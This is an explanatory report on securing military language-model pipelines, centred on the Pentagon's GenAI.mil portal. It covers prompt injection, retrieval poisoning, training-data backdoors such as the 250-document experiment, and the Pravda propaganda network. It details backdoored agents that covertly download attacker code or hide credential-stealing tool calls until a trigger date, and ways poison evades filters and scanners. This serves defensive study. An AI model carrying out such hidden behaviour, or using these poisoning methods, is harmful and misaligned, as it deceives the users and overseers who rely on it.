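# Security of military language-model pipelines: data poisoning, prompt injection, data leakage and mandatory adversarial testing

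## Military language-model pipelines and their weak points: the example of GenAI.mil

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting, fragment by fragment, what is likely to come next. Armed forces use such models to summarise reports, draft plans, search regulations and write software. Commercial companies supply many of these models and train them on huge collections of text, much of it from the public web. A military customer then adds its own documents, instructions, software connections and user accounts. The resulting pipeline covers everything from the raw data to the model's effects, including the training data, the model itself, the documents it receives, the tools it can operate, its outputs and the logs that record them.

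An attacker can target almost any point along that pipeline. Data poisoning means placing chosen material in the data a model learns from or retrieves, to change its behaviour. Prompt injection is text that a model treats as instructions although the person or system in charge did not issue it. Data leakage is the disclosure of information to someone not entitled to it. Passwords, encryption and isolated servers protect the machines on which a model runs, but they do much less against hostile text in a document the user is authorised to open. Defence ministries therefore have to ask whether repeated adversarial testing and minimum rules about data can compensate for this weakness, and whether anyone can make either compulsory.

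### The platform and its users

GenAI.mil is the portal through which the US Department of Defense (also called the Department of War under a 2025 executive order) gives service members, civilian employees and contractors access to commercial language models. It opened on 9 December 2025 with one product, Google's Gemini for Government (Department of War, *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform*, 2025). Government versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok followed on 31 August 2026 (Vincent, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*, 2026). Officials had also planned to offer Anthropic's Claude, but the plan failed when the company insisted on contract terms barring its use for mass surveillance of Americans and in lethal autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which a federal judge ruled illegal in late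 August.

All three products are cleared at Impact Level 5 (IL5). Impact Levels are the Pentagon's scale for cloud services. IL5 covers the most sensitive unclassified data, and IL6 covers data classified up to secret. Products cleared at IL5 can handle controlled unclassified information, such as maintenance records, which law or policy protects. In its launch release, the department said this certification made the tools "secure for operational use". But an Impact Level concerns the environment in which a service stores and processes data, not how a model behaves when a stored document contains a hostile instruction.

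Use of GenAI.mil grew fast. Officials said about 80,000 people in the department used generative AI before the launch. The Department of War's *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership* reported that the platform had passed one million unique users two months after the launch. DefenseScoop (2026) reported 1.5 million in June. At the end of that month, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, claimed 1.7 million users and more than 100,000 custom agents, according to a summary of his remarks in *Cameron Stanley* (Edwards, 2026).

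The autumn figures are harder to reconcile. On 22 September James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary, again put the number of users at 1.7 million, out of a workforce of three million, and estimated that half a million of them use generative AI nearly every day (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*). That same week, Graham (2026) reported a higher count in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*. The two figures cannot both be current counts of the same thing, since the platform cannot have had more users in one week than it has ever had. Mazol may have been repeating the summer's number. Either way, more than half of the workforce has tried the platform.

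An agent is a language model that can take actions through tools, such as searching files or sending messages, but most custom agents on GenAI.mil are simpler sets of saved instructions with some reference documents attached. Breaking Defense (2026) found that staff built over 103,000 of them in less than five weeks and had run 1.1 million sessions by mid-April, counting each use of an agent by one person as a session. That averages fewer than eleven uses per agent, and since a popular agent can collect thousands, most have probably gone unused. These agents matter for security because a person who opens a colleague's agent is working under instructions that somebody else wrote.

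The department intends to extend the models to more sensitive networks. Mazol named SIPR, which holds secret data; JWICS, which holds top-secret data; and the closed compartments known as special access programmes. Edwards's July account places several companies' products on the platform at Impact Levels 6 and 7 already, but in September Mazol still spoke of the move as a future one. Edwards was more likely describing deployments under the agreements that ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot* reports. The Pentagon signed these with eight companies in May to deploy AI on its classified networks, though not necessarily through GenAI.mil.

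### One request, from training data to logs

Suppose a logistics officer uploads a dozen unclassified readiness reports from subordinate units, listing vehicles awaiting parts, overdue inspections and fuel on hand, and asks for a one-page summary. An OpenAI official suggested a similar use to Nextgov in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026), saying that logisticians might use the product to reconcile supply and maintenance updates.

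*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) divides a language-model system into eight stages, four of which are complete before the officer logs in. In data collection and pretraining, a developer gathers vast amounts of text and trains the model to predict it, adjusting billions of numerical weights to reduce the errors. Anyone who can publish text where the developer collects it can attempt data poisoning. The attacker may want to slant the model's output generally or to plant a backdoor, which is behaviour learned in training that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. A backdoored model could summarise readiness reports accurately except when they contain a particular phrase, and then understate shortages, so the officer would see no warning in ordinary use.

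Information can also leak from this stage. Models memorise some passages of their training data, especially rare or repeated ones, and a later user can sometimes recover them with the right questions. The officer's reports can leak this way only if someone trains a model on them.

The developer next trains the raw model on worked examples and human ratings so that it follows requests but declines certain ones. A customer can then train it further on its own vocabulary and doctrine, a step called fine-tuning. Tampering at this stage requires access to a much smaller body of data, and a contractor who prepares the examples has that access. Fine-tuning on the department's own reports would also make parts of their contents accessible to everyone who can query the model.

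Packaging then turns the model into files: the weights, the code that runs them and the tokenizer, which splits text into fragments. A supply-chain attacker can alter any of these files on the way to the customer, and a thief who copies the weights also obtains any training data the model has memorised. Digital signatures let the recipient detect files altered in transit, but they don't reveal poisoning that the developer missed before signing.

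When the officer types a request, the platform's software combines it with standing instructions from the vendor or an agent's author and passes everything to the model as one text. At this point a user can attempt a jailbreak, an input that gets the model to break its own rules, for instance by explaining something its developer trained it to refuse. Prompt injection is defined by whose instructions the model follows. In indirect prompt injection, a stranger's instructions arrive inside a document, email or web page and steer the model while it is working for the officer, who is the victim.

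Hashemi Natanzi and Tang acknowledge that jailbreaks and prompt injections overlap, since an injection can aim to break the model's rules. The difference still matters for defence, because training a model to refuse dangerous requests helps against jailbreaks but gives little protection against an injected instruction to leave the fuel figures out of the summary. That instruction would be proper if the officer had issued it.

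The reports reach the model through retrieval-augmented generation (retrieval for short), in which software fetches documents when a user asks a question and gives them to the model to use in its answer. Anyone who wrote or edited one of the twelve reports can therefore put text into the prompt. They could poison the data by planting a false stock figure, or attempt an indirect prompt injection by adding a sentence addressed to the model. The injection can work because the model receives instructions and source material in the same stream of text.

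Gemini's answers on the platform also draw on the web. The department advertised this grounding in Google Search results as a way to make outputs more reliable and reduce invented answers, and it may well do so for everyday questions. It also gives people who run websites a way to put text into the prompt. In *The era of GenAI.mil is here* (DefenseScoop, 2025), a defence official said that the product appeared to use a store of cached web pages, switched on by default, and called this "catastrophic for accuracy". Users could turn it off, but the official doubted that the average user would know to look for the setting. The department's earlier tools retrieved from collections that units or individuals had chosen themselves. The official's description doesn't settle whether search terms leak outside the system. A stored copy of the web would keep them inside, whereas a live search would show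 them to whoever operates the search engine.

An agent with tools could go beyond the summary and order the missing parts. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang stress that text that is harmless in an isolated chatbot becomes dangerous when the model can write to a database. GenAI.mil's agents were still fairly limited in what they could do in the spring of 2026. Silas Schaeffer, a contractor for the Joint Chiefs of Staff, complained in DefenseScoop's *Improved but incomplete* that they could draw only on public sources and uploaded files. They could not reach email or SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing system, and could not send anyone the briefings they produced. The platform kept no memory from one chat to the next. These limits also restricted attackers, who could use an injected instruction to spoil the officer's summary but not to email the reports to an outsider.

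The limits are loosening, for sound practical reasons. The Air Force Personnel Center's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* describes Grok for Government's persistent projects and reusable "playbooks" as a way to capture institutional knowledge. The Department of War said at the launch of ChatGPT Mil that it has files, projects and custom chatbots, with more features to come. In MeriTalk's *DOD Officials Detail Push to Make Data Ready for Mission AI* (2026), Andrew Mapes, Stanley's principal deputy, presented GenAI.mil as part of a wider effort to open up the department's data, which spans 800 sources. But stored projects can carry a planted instruction from one day's work into the next, and a model with access to more repositories can leak more data.

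The last stage covers the finished summary, the logs and system maintenance. An administrator who can open the logs can read what the officer asked and uploaded. An operator can change a safety setting or install a bad update. The summary may need more protection than any of the twelve reports. In MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*, Garrett Lee, a sales executive at Broadcom's security business, described a very similar hypothetical case, in which a model combines maintenance, supply, readiness and deployment data, each properly controlled, into a forecast of which units will struggle over the next 60 days. No single document contained that forecast. Lee has products to sell, but his reasoning doesn't depend on any special technology, and intelligence analysts have long drawn conclusions by combining separate pieces of information.

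Leakage can come from the weights, the retrieved files, the tools, the logs or the answer itself, and fixing one of these does not secure the others. For example, Hashemi Natanzi and Tang note that a defence against memorisation is useless if the retrieval system releases files too freely.

### Testing, doubts and undisclosed details

The fullest public account of how the Pentagon tests models for the platform comes from an unnamed former defence official, who told Nextgov that the process was "arduous". The Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs the department's networks, builds the environment. It finds the computing power, tracks users and their security conditions, and compiles the data that the model will use. The National Security Agency, which breaks foreign codes and protects US systems, looks for ways attackers might break into that environment or the model might get out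 of it. A serving official said that the military version is separate from the commercial one.

Work on ChatGPT Mil began in February 2026. In June an OpenAI official expected deployment in early July, but the launch came at the end of August. The nearly seven months of preparation could reflect thorough testing, but could also reflect paperwork and a shortage of computing capacity. Stanley has said that formal authorization to operate a system can take up to two years, and in September he said that computing capacity is what scares him about putting AI into everything.

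The former official mainly described a test of the container. The department's launch releases give a certification level but no test results. They leave out whether the testers planted hostile text in documents, how often such text worked, and whether anyone repeats the tests when a vendor replaces a model. Between December and May, the platform moved to newer versions of Gemini and gained agents and a programming interface, so the system in use by spring was rather different from the one that any launch test would have covered.

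Users had doubts from the first day. A pop-up on government computers announced the launch, and a senior Army official told DefenseScoop that people in the office wondered whether an adversary had hacked them. Service members asked where their queries went, who could see them and whether the vendors would train commercial models on them. Several wanted clear guidance on how long the system keeps its logs. Tyler Saltsman, an Army veteran, warned that people paste in too much context, including planning details and internal emails, to get a better answer, and that operators cannot know who wrote a commercial model's training data. He runs a company that sells AI systems to the military, so he has a commercial interest in raising these doubts, but the serving personnel who spoke to DefenseScoop shared his worry about prompts.

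The department's launch release promised all employees free training courses, but more than a week later DefenseScoop's sources also complained that they had seen no formal training and no comprehensive guide, apart from a ban on uploading personal data. That gap has since partly closed. By July 2026, an Air Force captain from Stanley's office was teaching sailors in Hawaii to build agents.

OpenAI promised in *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) that data on the platform stays in the government environment and is not used to train its "public or commercial models". Fortune (2026) also reported that ChatGPT Mil keeps data within its environment. The promise is useful, but it does not exclude training a government-only model on the same data, and it does not specify how long logs are kept or which administrators can read them. The Pentagon office in charge of the platform did not answer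 DefenseScoop's detailed questions in December. Google confirmed that the system uses retrieval and pointed to a document on how it curates its index, but did not answer the specific questions either.

### What military use changes

A company that runs a chatbot over its files faces most of the same weaknesses as a military pipeline. Yorkman and Reith's *Cybersecurity Challenges and Mitigations for LLMs in DoD Applications*, a 2025 survey from the Air Force Institute of Technology, divides the risks into two groups. Vulnerability-centric risks are weaknesses of the model itself, such as data leakage, bias and invented statements. Threat-centric risks come from deliberate attacks, chiefly prompt manipulation and data poisoning.

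The division between weaknesses and attacks is useful to a defence ministry because engineers can work steadily on a weakness, whereas an opponent changes tactics after each repair. The two categories overlap, however, since an opponent can deliberately cause leakage with an injected instruction. Yorkman and Reith also recommend retrieval as a remedy for invented statements. They assume that the system fetches verified information, which is true of a library of approved manuals but not of open web results.

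Military pipelines differ most plainly from civilian ones in who attacks them. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang list seven types of attacker, from an ordinary user to an insider with access to the logs, and note that one adversary can take several of these roles in turn. A criminal group will usually choose the role that takes the fewest resources. A foreign intelligence service can publish web pages for a developer to collect, compromise a software supplier and also recruit a clerk, and it can wait years for any of these to work.

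Because GenAI.mil is open to three million people, the risk from insiders such as clerks deserves some attention. An insider needs no technical skill to upload a doctored report, or to build an agent with skewed instructions and share it with the office. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang list long-standing defences against insiders, such as audit logs, approval by a second person and the separation of duties.

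Classification should help because software can enforce the labels on military data, but those labels are often wrong. In an August 2026 request to industry, the Air Force acknowledged high error rates and frequent overclassification, which it attributed partly to outdated programs, according to ExecutiveGov. Someone must also decide how to classify each new summary a model writes. The labels on the source documents may be too low for the summary, because combined information can reveal more than the separate documents do.

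Coalitions add partners whose security nobody can fully inspect. *Exploring Potential Prompt Injection Attacks in Federated Military LLMs and Their Mitigation* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2025) considers allies who train a shared model by federated learning. Each country trains a copy on its own data and sends only the changed weights to be merged with the others', so the raw documents never cross a border. Every member then receives the merged model for another round of training. The paper identifies four dangers. A member can extract another member's secrets by repeatedly querying the shared model. It can use the model while withholding its own good data. It can plant blind spots about a region or a type of equipment, or introduce falsehoods that spread to all the other members.

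The perspective paper describes four scenarios and proposes countermeasures, but it reports no experiment showing that any of the scenarios would succeed. It also classes all four as prompt injection, which is too broad a use of the term. Altering training data to spread falsehoods is data poisoning, and withholding data is a breach of trust between allies that requires no malicious text. The scenarios are still useful as a list of things to test before allies merge their model weights, and they apply both to a disloyal member and to one whose servers an enemy has penetrated.

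SIPR and JWICS are separated from the public internet, so a stranger cannot type questions into a model there, and an injected instruction has no easy way to send a file to an outside address. Yorkman and Reith recommend isolation for training as well, together with checks on every dataset and model update before use. The department can follow that advice for models it trains itself, but Google, OpenAI and xAI did the basic training of their models elsewhere, on data that the Pentagon did not choose. A backdoor planted during that training would enter the secret network in the model's weights. Its author would not need a connection to the model afterwards, because the trigger can be in an ordinary document that someone with a clearance brings in.

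## Training-data poisoning: the 250-document experiment

An attacker who wants to plant such a backdoor through the public web must get text into a training corpus of hundreds of billions of words or more. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that for at least one simple kind of backdoor, a larger corpus does not require more poison. Researchers had previously expressed the amount needed as a percentage of the training data. If an attack took 0.1% of the data, a larger corpus would need more poison, and the biggest commercial models would be the hardest to corrupt. Most of the team behind the paper worked at Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute or the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models.

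Earlier work had shown that outsiders can get text into a corpus. Some public datasets are only lists of web addresses, so each developer downloads the current pages. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed in 2023 that an attacker could buy expired domains on such a list and put new content there, as Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues recount in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026). Carlini's team also argued that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text.

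It was less clear whether a backdoor lasts. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues fine-tuned a version of Anthropic's Claude to misbehave when a trigger appeared in the prompt, and the backdoor survived standard safety training, especially in larger models. But an outsider who can only post text on the web cannot fine-tune the model. Yiming Zhang and colleagues instead poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining data. Backdoors that made the model produce gibberish survived later training, while those that made it answer harmful requests mostly did not.

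### The experiment

Souly and colleagues trained models from scratch at four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numerical weights that training adjusts). They usually used about 20 tokens, or text fragments, per parameter, a ratio that uses computing power efficiently. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the text. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount of text, and ran every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

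Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary public text, followed by the trigger (the word "SUDO" in angle brackets) and then several hundred randomly chosen tokens. A model that learns this pattern writes normally until the trigger appears, then produces gibberish.

To test whether the attack worked, the researchers gave each model 300 clean excerpts, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of what it wrote. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is. If a model gives every token a one-in-ten chance, the perplexity is 10. The researchers counted a rise of more than 50 after the trigger as a successful attack, because the text was visibly incoherent by that point.

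The attack failed at every model size with 100 poisoned documents and worked at every size with 250. With 500, models of all four sizes behaved almost identically. The table gives the results for 250 documents. The final rises are approximate, read from the charts Anthropic published with its own account of the study.

| Model size (parameters) | Training text (tokens) | Share taken by 250 documents | Final rise in perplexity |
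|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 240 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 410–520 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 400–500 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 400–500 |

The 250 documents total about 420,000 tokens. Their share of the training data was nearly 22 times smaller for the largest model than for the smallest, yet the attack succeeded on both. The smallest model ended with only about half the rise of the others, so the difference does not suggest that greater size protects a model.

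A defender who assumes that an attacker must poison 0.1% of the data would expect about 155,000 poisoned documents in the largest corpus, but the actual attack used 250, roughly 600 times fewer. Spot checks would rarely find them. If ordinary documents average 1,000 tokens, the corpus holds 260 million documents, and a reviewer who read a million at random would find about one poisoned document on average.

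The researchers repeated the test on Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, resuming its training to plant a different behaviour, a switch from English to German. Across poisoning rates from 0.1% to 5%, the outcome again depended on the number of poisoned examples. A likely reason is that clean text almost never contains the trigger, so adding more of it does little to contradict the planted rule. Souly and colleagues also point out that larger models need fewer examples to learn, which would offset any dilution.

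### From gibberish to harmful actions

Gibberish output is a nuisance that users notice at once. A military adversary would prefer a model that gives plausible wrong answers or leaks files. Anthropic says it remains unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviours, and that earlier researchers found such behaviours harder to plant. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) likewise objects that the gibberish result does not prove that 250 documents can install a complex policy for stealing data in a frontier model.

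Souly and colleagues did not establish that their backdoors would survive the training that turns a raw model into an assistant, and their small test suggests they would not. Training the German-switching models on German questions with English answers brought the attack success rate (here, the share of triggered prompts that produced German) close to zero in Pythia and below 30% in GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI model. But those examples corrected exactly the behaviour the researchers had planted, and a developer who doesn't know what an attacker planted cannot choose examples so well.

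The most worrying follow-up is *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* by Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026). They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of which was poisoned. They then used only clean data to train each model into an agent that types commands on a computer. The poison taught the models to respond to a certain trigger with a command that downloads a program from the attacker's server and runs it. The attacker can replace that program at any time, so one backdoor could serve many purposes.

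When the trigger was an ordinary-looking type of file path, the largest agent issued the hostile command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of the test prompts, compared with 51.9% for the middle-sized agent and 13.1% for the smallest. A single try would succeed less often, but a busy agent encounters such paths many times. When the trigger was a rare string of characters in material attached to an unrelated task, the largest agent's rate fell to 10.5%. Without a trigger, the poisoned agents almost never issued the command, and they scored as well as clean agents on tests of ability.

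These results needed far more poison than Souly's 250 documents. Calculated from the paper's figures, 0.1% of the corpus was about 500,000 documents, or 2,000 times as many. Hu and colleagues also tried 2,500 documents with the rare-string trigger, and the agent issued the command on 1.4% of prompts. That was a single training run, and in a run with twenty times as much poison the agent did so on only 0.8%, so the 1.4% is mainly evidence that the effect did not vanish.

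Graf and colleagues studied slanted opinions, which matter more for a model that only writes summaries. They added statements favouring one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus, to the training text of models with up to 1.3 billion parameters. At a poison rate of 0.1%, the largest model preferred the attacker's choice in 71.5% of comparisons before fine-tuning, against 52.5% for a clean model. After fine-tuning on clean conversations, the gap shrank to 2.6 points, which is hard to tell from noise with only 20 test pairs per rivalry.

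In that study, fine-tuning removed more of the poison from larger models, whereas Hu and colleagues found that larger models kept more of it. Both results may be right, because fine-tuning conversations can contain plenty of balanced comparisons but are unlikely to contain anything that contradicts a rule about a rare trigger. Neither team trained a model even a third the size of Souly's largest, so any claim about how the far larger models now in service would behave is an extrapolation.

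Planting false facts in a specialised field may require less poisoned data. *Data Security in Large Language Models* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) cites attacks that degraded medical answers by poisoning as little as 0.001% of the tokens. Graf and colleagues suspect that attackers could more easily saturate a language that has little text online. The same should be true of an obscure weapon or a remote garrison.

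### Poisoning the fine-tuning data

Souly and colleagues warn that an adversary could infiltrate the contractors who supply fine-tuning examples, but add that researchers have studied the practicalities of this attack less closely than those of poisoning web data.

The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests except when the trigger was present. The absolute number of poisoned examples again mattered most, even as the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. They found the same pattern with GPT-3.5-turbo, using OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. In the German-switching version, it took 50 to 90 poisoned examples to push the attack success rate above 80%, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples.

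The team fitted an equation to those runs:

attack success rate = (2/*n*)^(0.9^*β*)

Here *n* is the total number of examples and *β* the number of poisoned ones. By this equation, a dataset a hundred times larger needs only about five more poisoned examples. Souly and colleagues warn that other equations could fit the same range, so the exact number means little. The training settings had a larger effect. Lowering the learning rate, which sets how strongly each example changes the model, raised the number of poisoned examples needed on a small dataset from 20 to 90.

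An insider can poison training data without writing anything objectionable, so a reviewer who screens the data for dangerous material would find none. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) describes poisoned examples in which the only reply to a request containing the trigger is a word of agreement such as "Sure". A model fine-tuned on a few of these examples goes on to supply the harmful content itself.

An insider can plant hidden actions in an agent. *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) describes SilentCall, a fine-tuned agent that works properly until the computer's date reaches a chosen year. In at least 99.6% of requests that meet this date condition, it adds a second, hidden tool call that sends out login credentials. Its visible reply never mentions the call. The agent would pass an acceptance test run before that year unless the tester set the computer's clock forward.

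### What the defences catch

Developers filter web text before training, mainly to remove junk. Graf and colleagues measured how much poisoned text gets through by simulating hostile comments on ordinary web pages. Comment sections appeared on 3.4% of the pages they sampled from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. Text-extraction software kept about 72% of the simulated comments, and the filters kept 5.5% of those. Multiplying the three rates gives 0.13%, so an attacker would have to comment on roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned documents into the training data. Automated posting could reach that number, although the researchers did not test websites' protections against bots.

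The filters removed most of the comments because they removed most of the pages. Pages with natural comments got through at a similar rate, 7.2%, so the filters were not singling out the poisoned ones. Deduplication, which deletes repeated documents, made no difference because it compared whole pages, and two different articles with the same comment are still different pages.

Some developers also have a language model rewrite web text before training. This removed gibberish poison, the type used in the 250-document experiment, but left about two-thirds of the false claims intact. Hu and colleagues' most effective documents are even harder to filter because they state the planted rule in ordinary technical prose, like a manual or a change log. These worked far better than imitation chat transcripts, which a filter can recognise by their format.

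Further training on clean data weakens some backdoors but not others. In Souly's experiments, it slowly weakened the Pythia backdoor, and it nearly eliminated the Llama one when all the poison came at the start of fine-tuning and about 100,000 clean examples followed. It did not weaken the backdoor in Hu's largest agent, where the hostile command appeared on 92.0% of prompts after the first stage of clean training and 92.7% after the last.

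Microsoft (2026) released research in February on a scanner that checks finished models for three signs of a backdoor. First, a backdoored model's attention (the mechanism that weighs which parts of the input matter for the next word) concentrates on the trigger almost regardless of the rest of the prompt. Second, the model tends to have memorised the poisoned examples, so the right prompting makes it reproduce them. Third, it reacts even to partial or garbled versions of the trigger, so the scanner doesn't have to guess the exact string. The scanner extracts memorised text, picks out suspicious fragments and ranks them by how strongly they produce these signs.

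Microsoft tested the scanner on models from 270 million to 14 billion parameters. *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that it found 36 of 41 poisoned models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. That is a good score, but the testers had planted the backdoors themselves. Microsoft acknowledges that the scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same output and that it may miss other kinds of backdoor. A backdoor that makes a model write subtly insecure code, differently each time, is harder to reconstruct.

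Reliance on memorised text is another weakness. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested this premise on a backdoor that responds to a topic, an obsession with Harry Potter, instead of a fixed phrase. Of 512 outputs sampled from the model, one was related to the backdoor. The paper's scoring method ranked that output second, between two meaningless strings of numbers, so an analyst would still have had to recognise it.

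Evidence on the third sign is mixed too. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) supports Microsoft's claim that words other than the original trigger can set off a backdoor. But when Souly and colleagues tested one of their poisoned Llama models with similar-looking false triggers, it behaved normally 93% of the time. An attacker who trains a model to ignore false triggers would make the scanner's search harder.

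Other researchers look directly at a model's internal activity. *LLM Forensics* (2026), from the French research institute Inria, separated triggered prompts from ordinary ones almost perfectly in models of 1 and 8 billion parameters, and could suppress the backdoor by switching off some of the internal features involved. But the researchers knew the triggers beforehand, so the method could help engineers study or repair a known backdoor, which is much easier than finding one.

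Hu and colleagues therefore place more trust in controlling what an agent does. Whatever the trigger, the agent must eventually issue a command, and software can confine the agent, check the command against a list of permitted ones or ask a person to confirm it. *Model-as-a-Trojan* reports that monitoring tool calls also catches SilentCall, as does auditing the weights or questioning the model repeatedly at settings that make its output more random.

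### Vendor models, in-house tuning and downloads

None of these experiments used a military model, but they show fairly clearly that a vendor's closed model is the hardest kind for a defence ministry to check for itself. Microsoft's scanner needs the model files, so a customer who reaches Gemini, ChatGPT or Grok only through the vendor's interface cannot use it. Anthropic argues that poisoning somewhat favours the defender, who can inspect the data and the model after the attacker has committed to a plan. With a closed model, the vendor inspects both, but the armed forces bear most of the damage if it misses something. A contract could at least require the vendor to scan each new version and hand over the results.

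The department has one advantage over its vendors in testing. An ordinary-looking trigger aimed at the US military would probably appear in the department's own files, as a unit designation, a programme name or a standard folder path, for example. Its testers know these and can run thousands of them through a model, along with altered dates, to look for sudden changes in behaviour. For agents, controls on commands add a second barrier. These controls can't protect the logistics officer from a summary that understates a shortage, because the model has issued no command to block. To catch that, someone would have to compare a sample of summaries with the original reports.

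Insiders can tamper with an in-house fine-tuning set, but the set is small enough to inspect. At a minute per example, one person could read 10,000 examples in about 170 hours. The reviewer should look for unexplained recurring phrases and oddly short replies, as well as dangerous content. If different people wrote, approved and loaded the data, a lone contractor could not add 90 examples unseen. An insider who only wants to plant a false stock figure could more easily doctor a document that the model retrieves.

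Downloaded open-weight models allow the most scrutiny, since the buyer holds the files and can scan them. However, *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites work by Gloaguen and colleagues in which fine-tuning itself triggers the malicious behavior. Such a model could pass every test on arrival and become harmful once the customer trains it on military vocabulary, so the department would need to scan and test it again after its own fine-tuning.

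## Planted web content in retrieved answers: the Pravda network

An attacker who poisons training data has to wait for a developer to collect the text, train a model on it and release that model. A web page can influence an existing model's answers much sooner if the model searches the web before it answers. The best-known suspected case is the Pravda network, a group of websites that republish pro-Russian material in many languages. Researchers disagree about whether its operators built it to reach chatbots, and about how often it succeeds.

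### Millions of articles, few readers

VIGINUM, the French government service that tracks foreign influence operations, exposed the network in February 2024, when it had five domains aimed at European countries. The American Sunlight Project's *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025) counted 97 sites, with targets including Cameroon, North Korea, NATO and Emmanuel Macron. The sites carry only copied material. Software takes articles from Russian media such as RT and TASS and posts from Telegram channels, translates them and spreads them across the network.

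The usual figure for the Pravda network's output, 3.6 million articles a year, is an extrapolation by the American Sunlight Project, a research group in Washington. It counted what ten randomly chosen sites published in 48 hours in early 2025 and scaled up the average. One Serbian-language site produced more than half of the 2,134 articles in the sample, so a different ten sites could have given a very different total. The estimate was probably too low, because the sample left out the site aimed at the United States, which published 3,474 articles in two days.

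Output may have fallen since, at least in places. According to Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI*, the German broadcaster NDR found that the German site had published over 800,000 articles in three years, or about 730 a day, but averaged only 100 a day in June 2026.

Few people read the Pravda network's sites. The US site had 955 visits in December 2024, lasting 29 seconds on average, and the network's median Telegram channel had eight subscribers. The sites have no search box, and their pages often fail to scroll. The American Sunlight Project concluded that the most likely audience was search-engine crawlers and the programs that collect training text, and called the technique "LLM grooming". It also suggested two other motives, flooding the internet in general and making claims more believable through repetition, and noted that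 all three could be true at once.

Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) went further in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, written for NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. They declared it confirmed that the network was deliberately targeting chatbots. Part of their evidence was a talk in Moscow by John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist living there, who told Russian officials that "we can actually change worldwide AI". The talk shows an ambition among Russian propagandists, but it doesn't show why the Pravda sites exist, and cheap websites with no readers were common long before chatbots.

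The evidence of intent is stronger for a different operation. Glavcom's *Росія намагалася навчити чат-ботів просувати свої наративи* reports on a Bloomberg investigation of leaked documents from the Social Design Agency, a Russian contractor under Western sanctions. The agency planned about 200,000 web pages for Germany, partly to "train" six AI platforms. It is therefore reasonable to assume that someone in Russia is trying to influence chatbots through planted web content, whatever the Pravda operators intended.

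### How a planted page gets into an answer

For retrieval poisoning to work, the planted text must rank highly enough for the search software to pass it to the model, and must then influence the answer despite any other retrieved pages and any contrary information from the model's training. The text can be a plain false statement and does not need to contain injected instructions.

Wei Zou and colleagues ran a controlled version of the attack in *PoisonedRAG* (2024). For each target question, they added a handful of texts to a collection of millions. In the simplest version, each planted text consisted of the question itself, which made the retrieval software rank it highly, followed by a passage supporting the attacker's chosen answer. The models then usually gave that answer. Retrieval software passes only the few best matches to the model, so planted texts can crowd out correct documents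 that are still in the collection. Simple defences such as rewording the question before the search did not reliably stop the attack. But Zou's team chose the questions in advance and could add texts directly to the collection, whereas a propagandist has to guess what people will ask and get the texts into search results.

Planted content gets into answers most easily when there is a data void, a topic on which reputable sources have published little or nothing. The Global Disinformation Index (GDI)'s *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) gives the example of Volnoye, a Ukrainian village that Russia's defence ministry falsely claimed to have captured. GDI found no mainstream coverage of the supposed capture, because news agencies don't normally report that a village has not changed hands. When asked whether Russia had taken Volnoye, the French model Mistral Large answered,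 "Yes, as of August 2026".

Copying helps with both steps, since it gives the search engine more pages to find and makes one source look like many. The think tank Demos studied another Russian outlet, the sanctioned Foundation to Battle Injustice, and found that chatbots cited its content through 437 different links, a co-author writes in *AI Manipulation* (carlmiller.co).

### Why the audits disagree

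Sadeghi and Blachez tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories that the Pravda network had spread. The chatbots repeated the false story in 33.5% of answers, identified it as disinformation in 48.2% and reached no clear verdict in the rest, according to The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots*. A few weeks later, in April 2025, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues put 13 questions to four chatbots for *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025). Only 5% of the 416 answers supported a false claim, and 8% linked to a Pravda site.

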